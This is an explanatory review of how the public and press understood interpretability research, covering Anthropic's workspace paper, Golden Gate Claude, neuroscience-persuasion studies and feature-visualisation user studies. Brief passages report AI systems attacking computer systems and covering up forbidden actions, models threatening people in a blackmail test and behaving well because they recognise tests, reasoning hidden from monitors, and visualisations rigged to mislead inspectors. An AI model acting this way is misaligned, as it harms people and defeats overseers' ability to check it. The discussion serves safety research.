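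Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark, but they list several differences from the brain. When a person becomes aware of a faint image, brain activity jumps about a quarter of a second later, an effect they call ignition. They didn't think the first draft of the paper showed anything equivalent. Gurnee and colleagues then found that Claude's early layers represent both readings of ambiguous evidence, while later layers quickly settle on one. This is closer to ignition, though Dehaene and Naccache still don't consider it fully demonstrated. The brain also keeps information in its workspace through loops of activity, whereas a model passes information through its layers once for each token. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of events to connect one conversation to the next.

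The comparison has been most useful for suggesting experiments. Dehaene and Naccache proposed adapting a test of whether people can deliberately avoid an automatic response. The researchers gave Claude a passage that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then asked it to name either the country implied or a different one. When they removed "France" from the early workspace layers, Claude could still name France when asked, but it became about five times as likely to name France when told to name a different country. This fits the theory well, because deliberate control should need the workspace and an automatic response shouldn't. Someone who thought of Claude only as a text predictor would have had little reason to try the experiment.

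Dehaene and Naccache's doubts carry more weight than their praise, because they helped develop the theory that the paper appears to support. They also discussed drafts with Lindsey over several weeks, and Dehaene used Claude to help write the first draft of their commentary.

### What does "conscious" mean here?

The technical-sounding word "workspace" brings consciousness into the discussion. Philosophers distinguish access consciousness (information is available for reasoning, report and control) from phenomenal consciousness (there is something it is like to have an experience). Anthropic says that its results bear on access consciousness, and that its experiments don't show that Claude can have experiences.

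The distinction won't reassure everyone. Dehaene and Naccache believe that entering the workspace is all it takes for a person to be conscious of something. Someone who accepts both their theory and Anthropic's finding has reason to think that Claude is conscious to some degree. Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain. Scientists developed these theories to explain the difference between conscious and unconscious states in people, so the theories may leave out conditions that every person meets, such as having a living body. A model could have the workspace but lack one of those conditions.

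Lay readers are unlikely to know that so much depends on a disputed theory. Two lawyers, Forrest and Caravello, titled their podcast episode on the paper *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness*, which more or less takes the theory for granted. *J-Space*, an independent explainer, is a better example because it says that the result resembles access consciousness but that calling it "conscious" would be premature.

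### Does neuroscience make explanations more convincing?

Comparisons with the brain might also make a weak explanation seem stronger than it is. Psychologists have tested this, but with explanations of human behaviour rather than AI.

In the best-known study, Weisberg and colleagues (2008) asked people to rate explanations of 18 psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one only restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions also mentioned brain scans and frontal lobe circuitry, which added nothing to the explanation. The extra neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and to 22 students in a neuroscience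 class. It didn't make them more satisfying to 48 experts, who also found the good explanations less satisfying when neuroscience was added.

This effect has held up fairly well. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) repeated the test of bad explanations in five online experiments with 797 people. Combining their results with those of the original study, they estimated that neuroscience language raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57). Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1. If they were roughly bell-shaped, a random reader of the neuroscience version would give a higher rating than a random reader of the plain version about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the language made no difference.

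A related claim about brain images has much weaker support. McCabe and Castel reported in 2008 that people agreed more with a news article when a picture of a brain appeared beside it. Many researchers took up the finding, and *Empirical neuroenchantment* calls the study seminal. In the experiment with the largest effect, the image raised agreement by 0.26 points on a four-point scale. Michael and colleagues repeated that experiment ten times with 1,971 people. When they included the original data, the estimate fell to 0.07, with a confidence interval of 0.00 to 0.14. Farah and Hook, in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, also found little support for the idea that brain images are especially persuasive. Michael and colleagues suggest that the image may have added little because the article already contained neuroscience language.

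More recent results show that even the language effect depends on the reader and the example. In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) had 430 people online rate up to four explanations each. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. Unlike Weisberg and colleagues, they found no clear sign that it helped bad explanations more than good ones. They had planned to recruit 1,000 people, so they may have missed a small difference.

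Their classroom data point the other way. Over many years, 887 science students each rated one version of the "curse of knowledge" explanation, on a scale from −2 to 2:

| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With irrelevant neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Here the neuroscience barely changed how satisfying people found the bad explanation, and it made the good one less satisfying. But this was only one of the 18 findings, and in the online study the choice of finding affected ratings about as much as the quality of the explanation. Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect among lay people.

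These numbers don't apply directly to AI explainers, because the experiments used deliberately irrelevant neuroscience, while the workspace comparison led to real predictions about Claude. A closer equivalent would be a circular explanation, such as "Claude answered 8 because it worked out the number of legs", with or without the words "and a pattern lit up in its workspace". If the effect carries over, lay readers would find the version with those words slightly more satisfying, although the words add no information about how Claude got the answer.

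### Do descriptions of AI change what people believe?

Experiments suggest that swapping a few words changes how people see AI less than critics of mental vocabulary fear. These critics usually assume that such vocabulary has an effect, which is plausible because a metaphor explains something abstract through the properties of something familiar, as *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people use for AI, points out.

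*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) reports a survey in which 954 people read descriptions of fictitious AI products. Overall, they were no more likely to trust products described in human terms. Hou and colleagues ran a longer test with 815 people, most of whom read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. The researchers edited each article into two versions, writing in one that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible for harm, whether people could lose control of AI, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. The wording made little or no difference to their answers. A separate group read articles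 about the dangers of AI, and their views did change, so the test could detect a change.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, got a different result. They showed lay people in the United States either no video or a roughly five-minute video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. The videos shared a narrator, an introduction and a section on how models learn from data. The 470 participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. Those who watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine and tool videos didn't change the ratings. A second study of 604 people nine months later had the same outcome.

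The two findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues' companion video argued that a model can be a social partner, while Hou and colleagues changed only the wording. Hou and colleagues' opinion questions also didn't ask whether AI has a mind, and someone could come to believe that a model has intentions without changing their views on jobs or safety testing.

Nobody has run either test on an interpretability explainer. In its post on the global workspace, Anthropic argues at length that Claude can hold things in mind, reason silently and notice its own lapses. The post doesn't present Claude as a companion, but it is still more like the companion video than like a change of wording, so it could well raise people's estimates of Claude's mental capacities. The researchers are still debating, among other things, whether those higher estimates would be mistaken.

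Explaining how a model works may have a practical advantage. In Chen and colleagues' second study, people who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on a language model's answers when those answers contradicted themselves. The video explained how a model generates text, as an introduction to attribution graphs would, and it seems to have made people more careful without changing their view of whether the model has a mind.

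## What did the public and the press take from the demonstrations?

Posts and news reports from the time suggest that many technically minded people took one correct idea from Golden Gate Claude: researchers can find a concept inside a model and alter it to change what the model writes. It is even clearer that people had fun. These sources don't show what a typical visitor learned, because people choose whether to post, and most of those quoted below were developers, AI researchers or journalists.

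It is also hard to tell how many people the demo reached, because Anthropic's announcement gives no visitor numbers. According to Plushcap, an aggregator of company blog posts, the announcement got 169 points on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, but people can vote for a post without trying the demo. The 7,000 graphs that Neuronpedia's visitors had made by August 2025 are a better sign of use, though one person can make dozens.

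### What people wrote about the bridge

Willison, a software developer, called Golden Gate Claude "absurdly fun and weird" and said goodbye to it when it went offline. He also correctly explained that Anthropic had located features inside the model and boosted one of them while the model ran. Ten months later, he introduced Anthropic's circuit papers as a follow-up to the research behind the "delightful" Golden Gate Claude.

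*Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* (Mowshowitz, 2024) collects many other reactions, some of them delighted. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, had complained that every minute without access to the model was wasted, then wrote "I love anthropic". Kevin Roose, who had just covered the research for the *New York Times*, joked that companies could stop making language models because this was the best one.

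A user called Jskf made a more informative complaint, writing that the edit broke the model too much because the model misread questions as well as bringing up the bridge. Jskf wanted a slider for the clamped value. This is a good diagnosis, since Jskf recognised that somebody had chosen the strength and connected a high setting with the mistakes in the replies. But the word "clamped" comes from the technical paper, not the announcement, so Jskf probably hadn't learned all this by chatting.

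Others were too optimistic about steering. Mowshowitz guessed that it would be "absolutely super practically useful" and imagined sliders for brevity, humour and expertise. Davidad, a researcher who had been keen on steering for over a year, expected it to matter as much as system prompts within a few years. These were reasonable guesses in May 2024, but steering with features later did much worse than prompting in AxBench and in the Eiffel Tower project.

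Readers sometimes corrected each other. In *Extracting interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet*, a thread skybrian started on the forum Tildes, one reader was astonished that the model removed bugs after researchers weakened a feature for software bugs. The reader compared this to an old joke about adding the line "BUGS=0" to an important program. skybrian replied that language models are often unreliable and that the researchers hadn't tested how well the method worked.

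The correction was fair. Claude did rewrite faulty code without the bug, but only when the researchers added a symbol that opens a new line of code, and they described the result as delicate. The reader understood that features can be turned down, but wrongly took this result to be a dependable tool.

The demonstrations didn't charm everyone. In a developers' chat, *Ladies and gentlemen, Golden Gate Claude*, someone quoted Anthropic's statement that the company was more confident it was beginning to understand language models, and called the sentence terrifying, presumably because it implies that Anthropic had been selling something it didn't understand.

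### How accurate were the news reports?

Six short news reports give a rough idea of the press response, though they aren't a random sample. In May 2024, TIME, VentureBeat and Gizmodo covered the research on Claude 3 Sonnet, as did GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box*. The other two, Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) and Ubergizmo's *Can We See AI Think?* (2026), cover the global workspace paper.

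| Report | Mechanism | Limits | Reading or controlling the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | Groups of neurons match concepts, and changing them changes the output | Most features still missing, a full search too expensive, safety benefits unproven | Quotes Amodei on "progress" towards an MRI |
| VentureBeat | Same, with the tenfold setting for the bridge | Early work that found only a small share of the features | "A little like AI mind control" |
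| Gizmodo | Groups of neurons match concepts | No technical limits, but a warning about business motives | Quotes *Wired* on a "Rosetta Stone" |
| GZERO Media | Anthropic can turn features on or off | None | Hope of "much more control" soon |
| Axios | Claude holds ideas in a small internal workspace | Anthropic hasn't shown that Claude feels anything | Repeats Anthropic's claim that it can find unspoken thoughts |
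| Ubergizmo | Names the Jacobian lens without explaining it | Mentioned, but garbled | "A notable step" towards opening the black box |

The 2024 reports got the basic idea of a feature about right. Gizmodo explained how Anthropic found features but left out the most important experiment, in which researchers changed them. TIME was the most careful about the limits of the work, but it wrote that suppressing "each" of the groups of neurons altered Claude's behaviour, which makes it sound as if the researchers had tested millions of features rather than a small selection.

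VentureBeat gave a fairly detailed explanation, but it wrote in its headline that Anthropic had "tricked" Claude into thinking it was the bridge, and in the article it described Claude as "duped" into writing a scam email. Tricking a chatbot means telling it something misleading, so someone who remembered only the headline would have missed the difference between steering and prompting. VentureBeat published the article the day the paper came out, before the public could talk to Golden Gate Claude, so the demo can't have caused the confusion.

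Ubergizmo reported that "constraints related to token processing" make Claude's answers bypass its internal reasoning space. This seems to conflate two separate points. The lens can name only single tokens, and much of Claude's fluent writing doesn't depend on the patterns the lens picks out.

Claims about the research also tended to grow stronger as people passed them on. TIME called the work a breakthrough "toward solving" the black-box problem. ArnoldIT's *Can Anthropic Break Into the AI Black Box?* (2024), a blog post about TIME's report, said Anthropic "may have found the solution", though it also questioned whether the method would work.

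GZERO Media similarly cited Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, for the hope that companies will "soon" have much more control, but he gave no date in the words it quoted. Roose (2024) reported in *Artificial intelligence black boxes just got a little less mysterious* that Andreas saw a hopeful sign that large-scale interpretability might be possible. Mowshowitz found Roose's coverage reasonably accurate but worried that it made the progress seem bigger than it was.

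The most extreme claim came before the bridge demo, when the venture capital firm a16z told Britain's House of Lords in writing that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Mowshowitz called this a lie, and Nanda agreed that a16z was lying rather than misled by Anthropic's publicity. If they are right, the testimony suggests that an exaggerated account of interpretability can be useful to people arguing against safety rules, but it isn't evidence that the public was confused.

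### Tracing thoughts in 2025

Some reports on the circuit papers were quite careful. TechSpot stressed that language models were still among the least understood mass-market technologies. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* correctly explained the bridge experiment, including that the effect lasted only until researchers reversed the boost, and then presented circuits as the next step. Fast Company Middle East quoted the Anthropic researcher Josh Batson on the aim of explaining why a model writes one word instead of another.

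Here too, headlines were less accurate than the articles. The headline of Pastor and Alfaro's *AI Models Have Always Been a Big Black Box* implied that AI models had been a mystery "until now", but the article said only that the mystery might end soon.

Careful statements can also be easy to misread. In one experiment, Claude claimed to have done a calculation, and Batson told Fortune (2025) that Anthropic's techniques revealed "no evidence at all" that it had. Attribution graphs miss much of what the model computes, so this does not prove that no calculation took place, though a reader could easily think it does.

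### A workspace, or a conscious machine?

By July 2026 the argument had largely moved from whether researchers could look inside Claude to whether Claude was conscious. In an article for IBM, *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI*, Bergmann (2026) observed that both supporters and critics often took Anthropic to be claiming that its models are conscious. *J-Space* joked that researchers seemed to have read Claude's mind again, but this time the headlines said they had found consciousness.

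Anthropic had said that its results don't show whether Claude has experiences. But its paper used "conscious" more than 200 times, by Axios's count, so Anthropic can't blame all of the confusion on careless readers. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* made the deeper criticism that the workspace theory becomes trivial if it is reduced to reportability, and that the Jacobian lens searches specifically for patterns a model can readily report.

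Press coverage also tended to describe the workspace as a place. Axios described "a separate area" that Claude uses for planning. Max (2026), in *别睡了，Anthropic今天凌晨发的东西，可能是AGI竞赛的分水岭*, an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, went further and claimed that Anthropic had found the physical location of Claude's thinking. Anthropic had not found such a location. A J-space pattern is a direction in the model's activations, and the numbers that make it up also contribute to patterns outside the J-space.

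Yet Max explained the soccer and rugby experiment well by asking whether the J-space was only a scoreboard that records decisions made elsewhere. If it had been, editing it would have changed nothing. Readers of that article could therefore have learned why researchers intervene in a model and still have misunderstood what the researchers were editing.

Bergmann's article, by contrast, explains the Jacobian carefully and corrects the claim about consciousness, but it also says that "until now" nobody could make sense of a model's intermediate layers. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from a middle layer, and the public had been able to chat with Golden Gate Claude two years earlier.

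*Anthropic研究发现Claude内部自发组织出类人类意识机制的结构* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, argued that talk of consciousness had overshadowed the more important result from the blackmail test. If models behave well partly because they recognise tests, then safety tests may measure test-taking skill more than values. This is a good point, but the commentary didn't mention that switching off the relevant patterns led to threats only some of the time.

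### What the makers say the work is for

Anthropic promised only that talking to Golden Gate Claude would let people see the impact of its research, not that it would teach them how language models work. Olah, who led the research, hoped that features could help monitor models in use, test whether safety training had worked, and support a positive case that a model is safe. In 2026 the emphasis was more on surveillance. Axios quotes a claim from a company video that researchers can find what Claude is thinking "but not telling us".

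On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had changed direction over the past year. Its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, work that produced the bridge feature and the attribution graphs. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, but continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

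One reason is that models' written reasoning may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, people who read only the text will miss more problems.

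AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey writes that such incidents create a need for forensic investigation and "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment".

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well.

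Explaining an incident to the public is much harder than demonstrating Golden Gate Claude. Users lost little if they misunderstood why it kept talking about tolls. But if a company's model attacks someone's computers, the public needs to judge an explanation from a company that has an interest in the answer. That explanation is also likely to include claims about what the model noticed or intended, which are the hardest for outsiders to check.

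### Understanding, entertainment or goodwill?

In 2024, Nanda thought that much of the excitement came from people who had never come across steering and found it new that anyone could make a model obsessed with a bridge. If he was right, the research and the demo introduced many people to a true and fairly important idea, which supports the case that the public gained some understanding. Willison, Jskf and the readers on Tildes could all put the idea in their own words. The lesson is modest, but it corrects the common assumption that the only thing anyone can do with a language model is talk to it.

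People can know the idea without yet being able to use it. Mowshowitz read the paper closely enough to work through its equations, but he wrote that he hadn't instinctively predicted that Claude would attack itself when researchers turned up the feature for hatred and slurs. The result made sense to him afterwards. Most visitors would probably have done no better.

Willison both enjoyed the demo and learned from it, and the fun may be why he still remembered it ten months later. There is also some support for the view that the demo was mainly entertainment. People shared jokes and absurd recipes, and Mowshowitz summed it up as "a great time was had by all". The humour didn't depend on interpretability, since an ordinary chatbot with the right prompt could have written similar replies.

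Nanda's observation also suggests that the demonstrations earned Anthropic goodwill. People who had never heard of steering may have credited Anthropic with inventing it, although researchers had already steered smaller models. Max is a clearer example. He had assumed that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper had joined Anthropic for money or because of Amodei's charm. After reading the workspace paper, he thought the research might be the real reason. Huxiu's commentary suggests that Anthropic has a commercial motive to encourage such reactions, because when rival models have similar abilities, a humanlike inner life is a selling point that no benchmark can refute.

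Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made the harshest version of this charge in 2024, when he said he was beginning to worry that "safety washing" explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did. Before the paper on Claude 3 Sonnet came out, he had published ten predictions about it. He assigned probabilities of 80% to 99% to three modest results, such as people judging features by eye, and 5% to 25% to seven more useful ones, such as finding and fixing a new kind of flaw. The paper included all three modest results and none of the other seven.

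Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations, but by his own numbers the shortfall was small. The seven probabilities add up to 1, so he expected about one of those results. If they were independent, the chance of getting none was

0.80 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.33

An outcome with a one-in-three chance is weak evidence about the paper and even weaker evidence about anyone's motives. Casper's stronger criticism was that Anthropic hadn't shown that its features beat simpler tools at useful tasks, and later comparisons of steering with prompting supported him. Mowshowitz thought Casper was holding the paper to an unreasonable standard and was confident that the safety team wanted to make real progress. But he also thought Anthropic's overall presentation made hype too easy.

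Publicity of this kind can also backfire. The Golden Gate Claude announcement alarmed at least one developer, Gizmodo warned its readers about business motives, and Ubergizmo reported complaints about marketing language. A good opinion of Anthropic might also be partly deserved, since it published its methods in detail. The worry is that some people may conclude from a funny chatbot that the company has its models under control.

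### How to find out

A fairly cheap experiment could distinguish between these explanations. One group of people with no technical training would read the announcement and spend ten minutes with Golden Gate Claude. A second group would spend ten minutes with a Claude model, knowing that Anthropic had simply instructed it to love the bridge. A third group would only read the announcement. A week later, everyone would predict the results of new edits, including a few with surprising results, and rate Anthropic.

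| Main effect of the demo | Predictions about new edits | Opinion of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Better after Golden Gate Claude than in either other group | Could go either way |
| Entertainment | No difference | No lasting difference |
| Goodwill | No difference | Higher after Golden Gate Claude, even among people who predict badly |

If people who only read the announcement predicted as well as those who used the chat, the text would explain the result, not the chat. With about 170 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 65% of one group and 50% of the other got a typical prediction right.

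Nobody quoted above ran such a test, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention one. The company could also learn something from the demo's conversation logs, if it kept them. Visitors who told the model to stop, or asked what Anthropic had done to it, were at least probing how it worked, while those who only asked for love stories probably just wanted to be amused.

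## Do pictures of features help people predict what a network will do?

No such experiment exists for Golden Gate Claude, but researchers have run similar ones on an older kind of demonstration. Since 2015 the public has been able to see pictures of what parts of an image-recognition network respond to. These pictures help people predict which photographs will activate a unit, but ordinary photographs help more. Both help much less when the test photographs are even slightly less extreme than the examples.

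### From DeepDream to Microscope

The best-known early pictures came from *Inceptionism*, a June 2015 Google blog post by Alexander Mordvintsev, Chris Olah and Mike Tyka. Google soon released the code under the name DeepDream. The program changes a photograph to strengthen whatever one layer of the network is already responding to. If part of a cloud weakly activates units for dogs, the program makes that part look slightly more like a dog, which activates the units more, and the process repeats. People ran it on their own photographs and shared the results, which were full of dogs and eyes.

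DeepDream and Golden Gate Claude appeal for much the same reason, because both exaggerate something inside a network until it dominates the result. DeepDream does this by changing the input, while Golden Gate Claude does it by clamping, which changes the network's activations directly.

Later galleries were more systematic. In 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published *Feature Visualization*, an online article with pictures for many units of GoogLeNet, a Google network also known as Inception V1. OpenAI's Microscope had pages for individual units, rather like Neuronpedia's feature dashboards. A more recent site, Lens, shows the most important concepts that the network ResNet50 uses to recognise each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

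### How a program draws what a unit prefers

Researchers call the synthetic images in these galleries feature visualisations. Each shows a pattern that strongly activates one unit, and the usual procedure for making it is:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run the network on it and record the unit's activation.
3. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation.
4. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases it.
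5. Repeat a few hundred times.

Suppose a unit responds to only two pixels, each with brightness from 0 to 1, and its activation is the left pixel's brightness minus the right pixel's. Both start at 0.5. Brightening the left pixel or darkening the right one increases the activation, so the program does both until the left is at 1 and the right is at 0. The resulting picture is a sharp edge, and the activation is 1.

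On a real network, this simple version tends to produce patterns that activate the unit strongly but look like noise to a person. Designers therefore add a penalty for unnatural images, as Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. The program then looks for the image with the highest value of

activation − λ × penalty

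where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty in the two-pixel example is the squared difference between the pixels and λ is 1, the best difference is 0.5 instead of 1. The program stops at (0.75, 0.25), a soft edge with an activation of only 0.5. The unit is the same as before, but the picture of it has changed.

Another common trick is to shift, rotate or crop the image a little at each step, which favours patterns that still activate the unit after these changes. But this can lower the activation. When Fel and colleagues removed the random cropping and noise from their own method, the activation rose from about 5 to about 12, but the pictures looked less like natural photographs. A picture in a gallery is therefore a compromise between what activates the unit most and what a person can make sense of.

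### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people learn anything about a unit from the pictures. Participants in a forced-choice task studied reference images for one unit of Inception V1, then picked which of two new photographs activated it more strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. The task is a form of forward simulation in which participants predict the activation of one unit inside the network instead of the network's final answer.

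In the first experiment, ten people saw synthetic images, natural photographs that activated the unit strongly, or no reference images. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline for comparison with the synthetic images. People were right 82% of the time with the synthetic images, 92% with the photographs, and close to chance without references. They were also more confident with the photographs, and their correct answers came almost four seconds faster.

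A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the advantage of photographs and tested what happened with fewer references. If we assume that people either know the answer or guess, we can estimate how often they knew:

share known = (share correct − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

| Reference images | Correct | Share known |
|---|---|---|
| Nine photographs | 92% | 84% |
| Nine synthetic images | 82% | 64% |
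| One photograph | 73% | 46% |
| One synthetic image | 65% | 30% |

The assumption is crude, since people's hunches are often better than guesses. But the last row is a useful warning, because articles about neural networks often illustrate a unit with a single synthetic image.

The second experiment also compared lay people with people who knew about this kind of network and found no significant difference, though with only 23 participants it could have missed a small one. The result is still encouraging for public galleries because it suggests that people don't need technical training to see what a set of images has in common.

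The researchers also checked whether the published pictures were unusually clear by comparing units that Olah and his colleagues had picked as easy to interpret with units chosen at random. People did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference wasn't significant. Hand-picking therefore doesn't seem to explain the good results here, although the choice of feature mattered a lot in demonstrations of steering.

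However, people can do well on this task without knowing what a unit is. In a later experiment, reported in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) avoided the word "activation" and told participants that a machine "favoured" some images. This was a sensible design, but it means that a high score is evidence that a participant spotted a pattern, not that they understood the network.

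### Which part of the photograph matters?

Supporters of synthetic images had a good reply to the first result. The photographs that activate a unit may all show dogs' faces, which include eyes, so a viewer can't tell whether the unit responds to the face or the eyes. A synthetic image might show only the eye, because the program adds only what increases the activation.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested this claim with 323 people online. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a square patch, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. If the unit responded to eyes, for example, someone who knew this should have picked the copy in which the eyes were visible.

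| Reference images | Correct |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | about 68% |
| Photographs, mixtures of the two, or photographs blurred except for one patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

The synthetic images gave people no clear advantage over the alternatives. The two researchers who led the study took the test themselves and found no advantage either, so careless online participants can't explain the result.

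People without references still got 60% right (last row), because they could make a reasonable guess from the photograph, for example by assuming that a patch over the main object matters more than one over blue sky. The synthetic images improved on this common sense by about 8 points, compared with 18 points over chance. With 60% as the baseline in the formula above, people learned the answer from the pictures in only about 20% of the cases they would otherwise have got wrong.

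Heat maps, a more direct method, colour the regions of a photograph that contributed most to a network's decision. But in his thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), Fel writes that they were of little use to real users in complex cases, though good enough to reveal biases in simpler ones. He suggests this may be partly because a heat map shows where a network is "looking" but not what it detects there. This was part of the motivation for Lens, which shows concepts.

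### Bigger networks and less extreme photographs

All of these tests used the same network, from 2014. Newer, larger networks might be easier to interpret, since they have more units and each unit could represent fewer things. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the forced-choice task on nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants and 767 units. The networks had between 7 million and 89 million adjustable numbers and were trained on between about one million and 400 million images.

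The larger networks were no easier to interpret. People scored roughly 80% with photographs on all nine networks, and slightly lower on two of the newest designs than on the 2014 network. Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did on every network where the researchers tried both. Synthetic images were noticeably more helpful for a network trained to resist tiny misleading changes to its input than for the standard version, but photographs were still far better.

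The 80% score came from a task that was as easy as the researchers could make it, because the two test photographs were among those that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. The researchers then ran harder versions on two of the networks, keeping the same reference images but using test photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations.

Performance fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic images it dropped almost to chance. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99 out of 100 photographs do, though in a collection of a million, 10,000 would activate it more. The units that people found easiest in the first version weren't reliably the easiest in the harder versions.

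One objection is that a unit might respond to different things at different strengths, so it would be unfair to show people examples of one thing and test them on another. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the units' activations but found only a smooth decline. This makes the objection less likely to be right but doesn't rule it out, because the language-model neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to steam engines could have a smooth decline too. Either way, the result suggests that galleries of only the strongest examples are a poor guide to a unit's weaker responses.

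### A shortcut in the test

The forced-choice task also has a flaw that researchers took several years to measure. Participants usually see two sets of references, one that activates the unit strongly and one that barely activates it. If the second set is full of corn and one of the test photographs shows corn, a participant can rule out that photograph without knowing what the unit responds to.

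*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) checked how much this matters by replacing the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range. These contain almost no information about the unit, so people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a newer network.

The earlier study scored ResNet-50 at 83% and ViT-B/32 at 80%, so ResNet-50 seemed easier to interpret. But ResNet-50 is only about 23 points above its new baseline, while ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own, so ViT-B/32 now seems easier to interpret.

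The shortcut may also have inflated the 82% and 92% in the original experiment. The condition without references wouldn't have revealed this, because it removed both sets. But the shortcut probably doesn't explain the advantage of photographs over synthetic images, because people also did better with photographs when they saw just one strongly activating image and nothing to contrast it with.

### Can better pictures close the gap?

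Perhaps the synthetic images did badly only because the method for making them was poor. Fel and colleagues found that the standard method from 2017 works badly on modern networks, filling the pictures with fine, noisy detail. Their replacement, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. Earlier research had found that people recognise objects mainly from the phases.

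MACO sets every magnitude to its average in natural photographs and lets the program adjust only the phases. Natural photographs contain relatively little fine detail, so fixing the magnitudes stops the program from filling the picture with it and makes the separate penalty unnecessary.

The researchers tested MACO on three networks with 174 people recruited through the website Prolific, using the task with covered patches. People who saw MACO's pictures did significantly better than people who saw pictures from the 2017 method. Those who saw the older pictures didn't do significantly better than people who saw none.

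This is good evidence that the quality of the pictures matters. But no group in the experiment saw photographs, so we can't tell from it whether MACO's pictures now help people as much as photographs do. The experiment also used only units in the final layer, each of which stands for a whole category such as "white shark". What a shark unit should respond to is easier to describe than what a unit in the middle of the network responds to.

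*VITAL* (2025) describes an even newer method. In its user study, people found the pictures easier to interpret than those from other methods, especially for categories such as hamburgers and grand pianos.

Fel and colleagues acknowledge that more natural pictures could also have a drawback. If a network relies on something strange, an accurate picture of it may have to look strange too. For example, if a "shark" unit responds mostly to a certain texture of blue water, a method that favours realistic sharks could hide that texture, which is what a visitor most needs to know about.

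### Why a picture can't guarantee a correct prediction

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (*Don't trust your eyes*, 2024) argue that the problem is more fundamental than picture quality. They first showed that someone with access to a network can make its pictures misleading. They altered Inception V1 so that a unit for feathers still responded to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualisation showed something unrelated, such as the Mona Lisa. When they did this throughout the last layer, the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

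Most people who publish a gallery have no reason to do this. But a company that wanted to hide something from a regulator might, so an inspector shouldn't rely on such pictures alone.

The researchers then checked an unmodified network. If a synthetic picture for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats throughout the network. They compared activation patterns at each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. The synthetic images scored about 0 for the first two-thirds of the network, so in those layers a synthetic cat was no more like a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

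This may help explain why photographs are better references. But the result applies only to the 2017 method on one network, and a newer method could do better on the same check.

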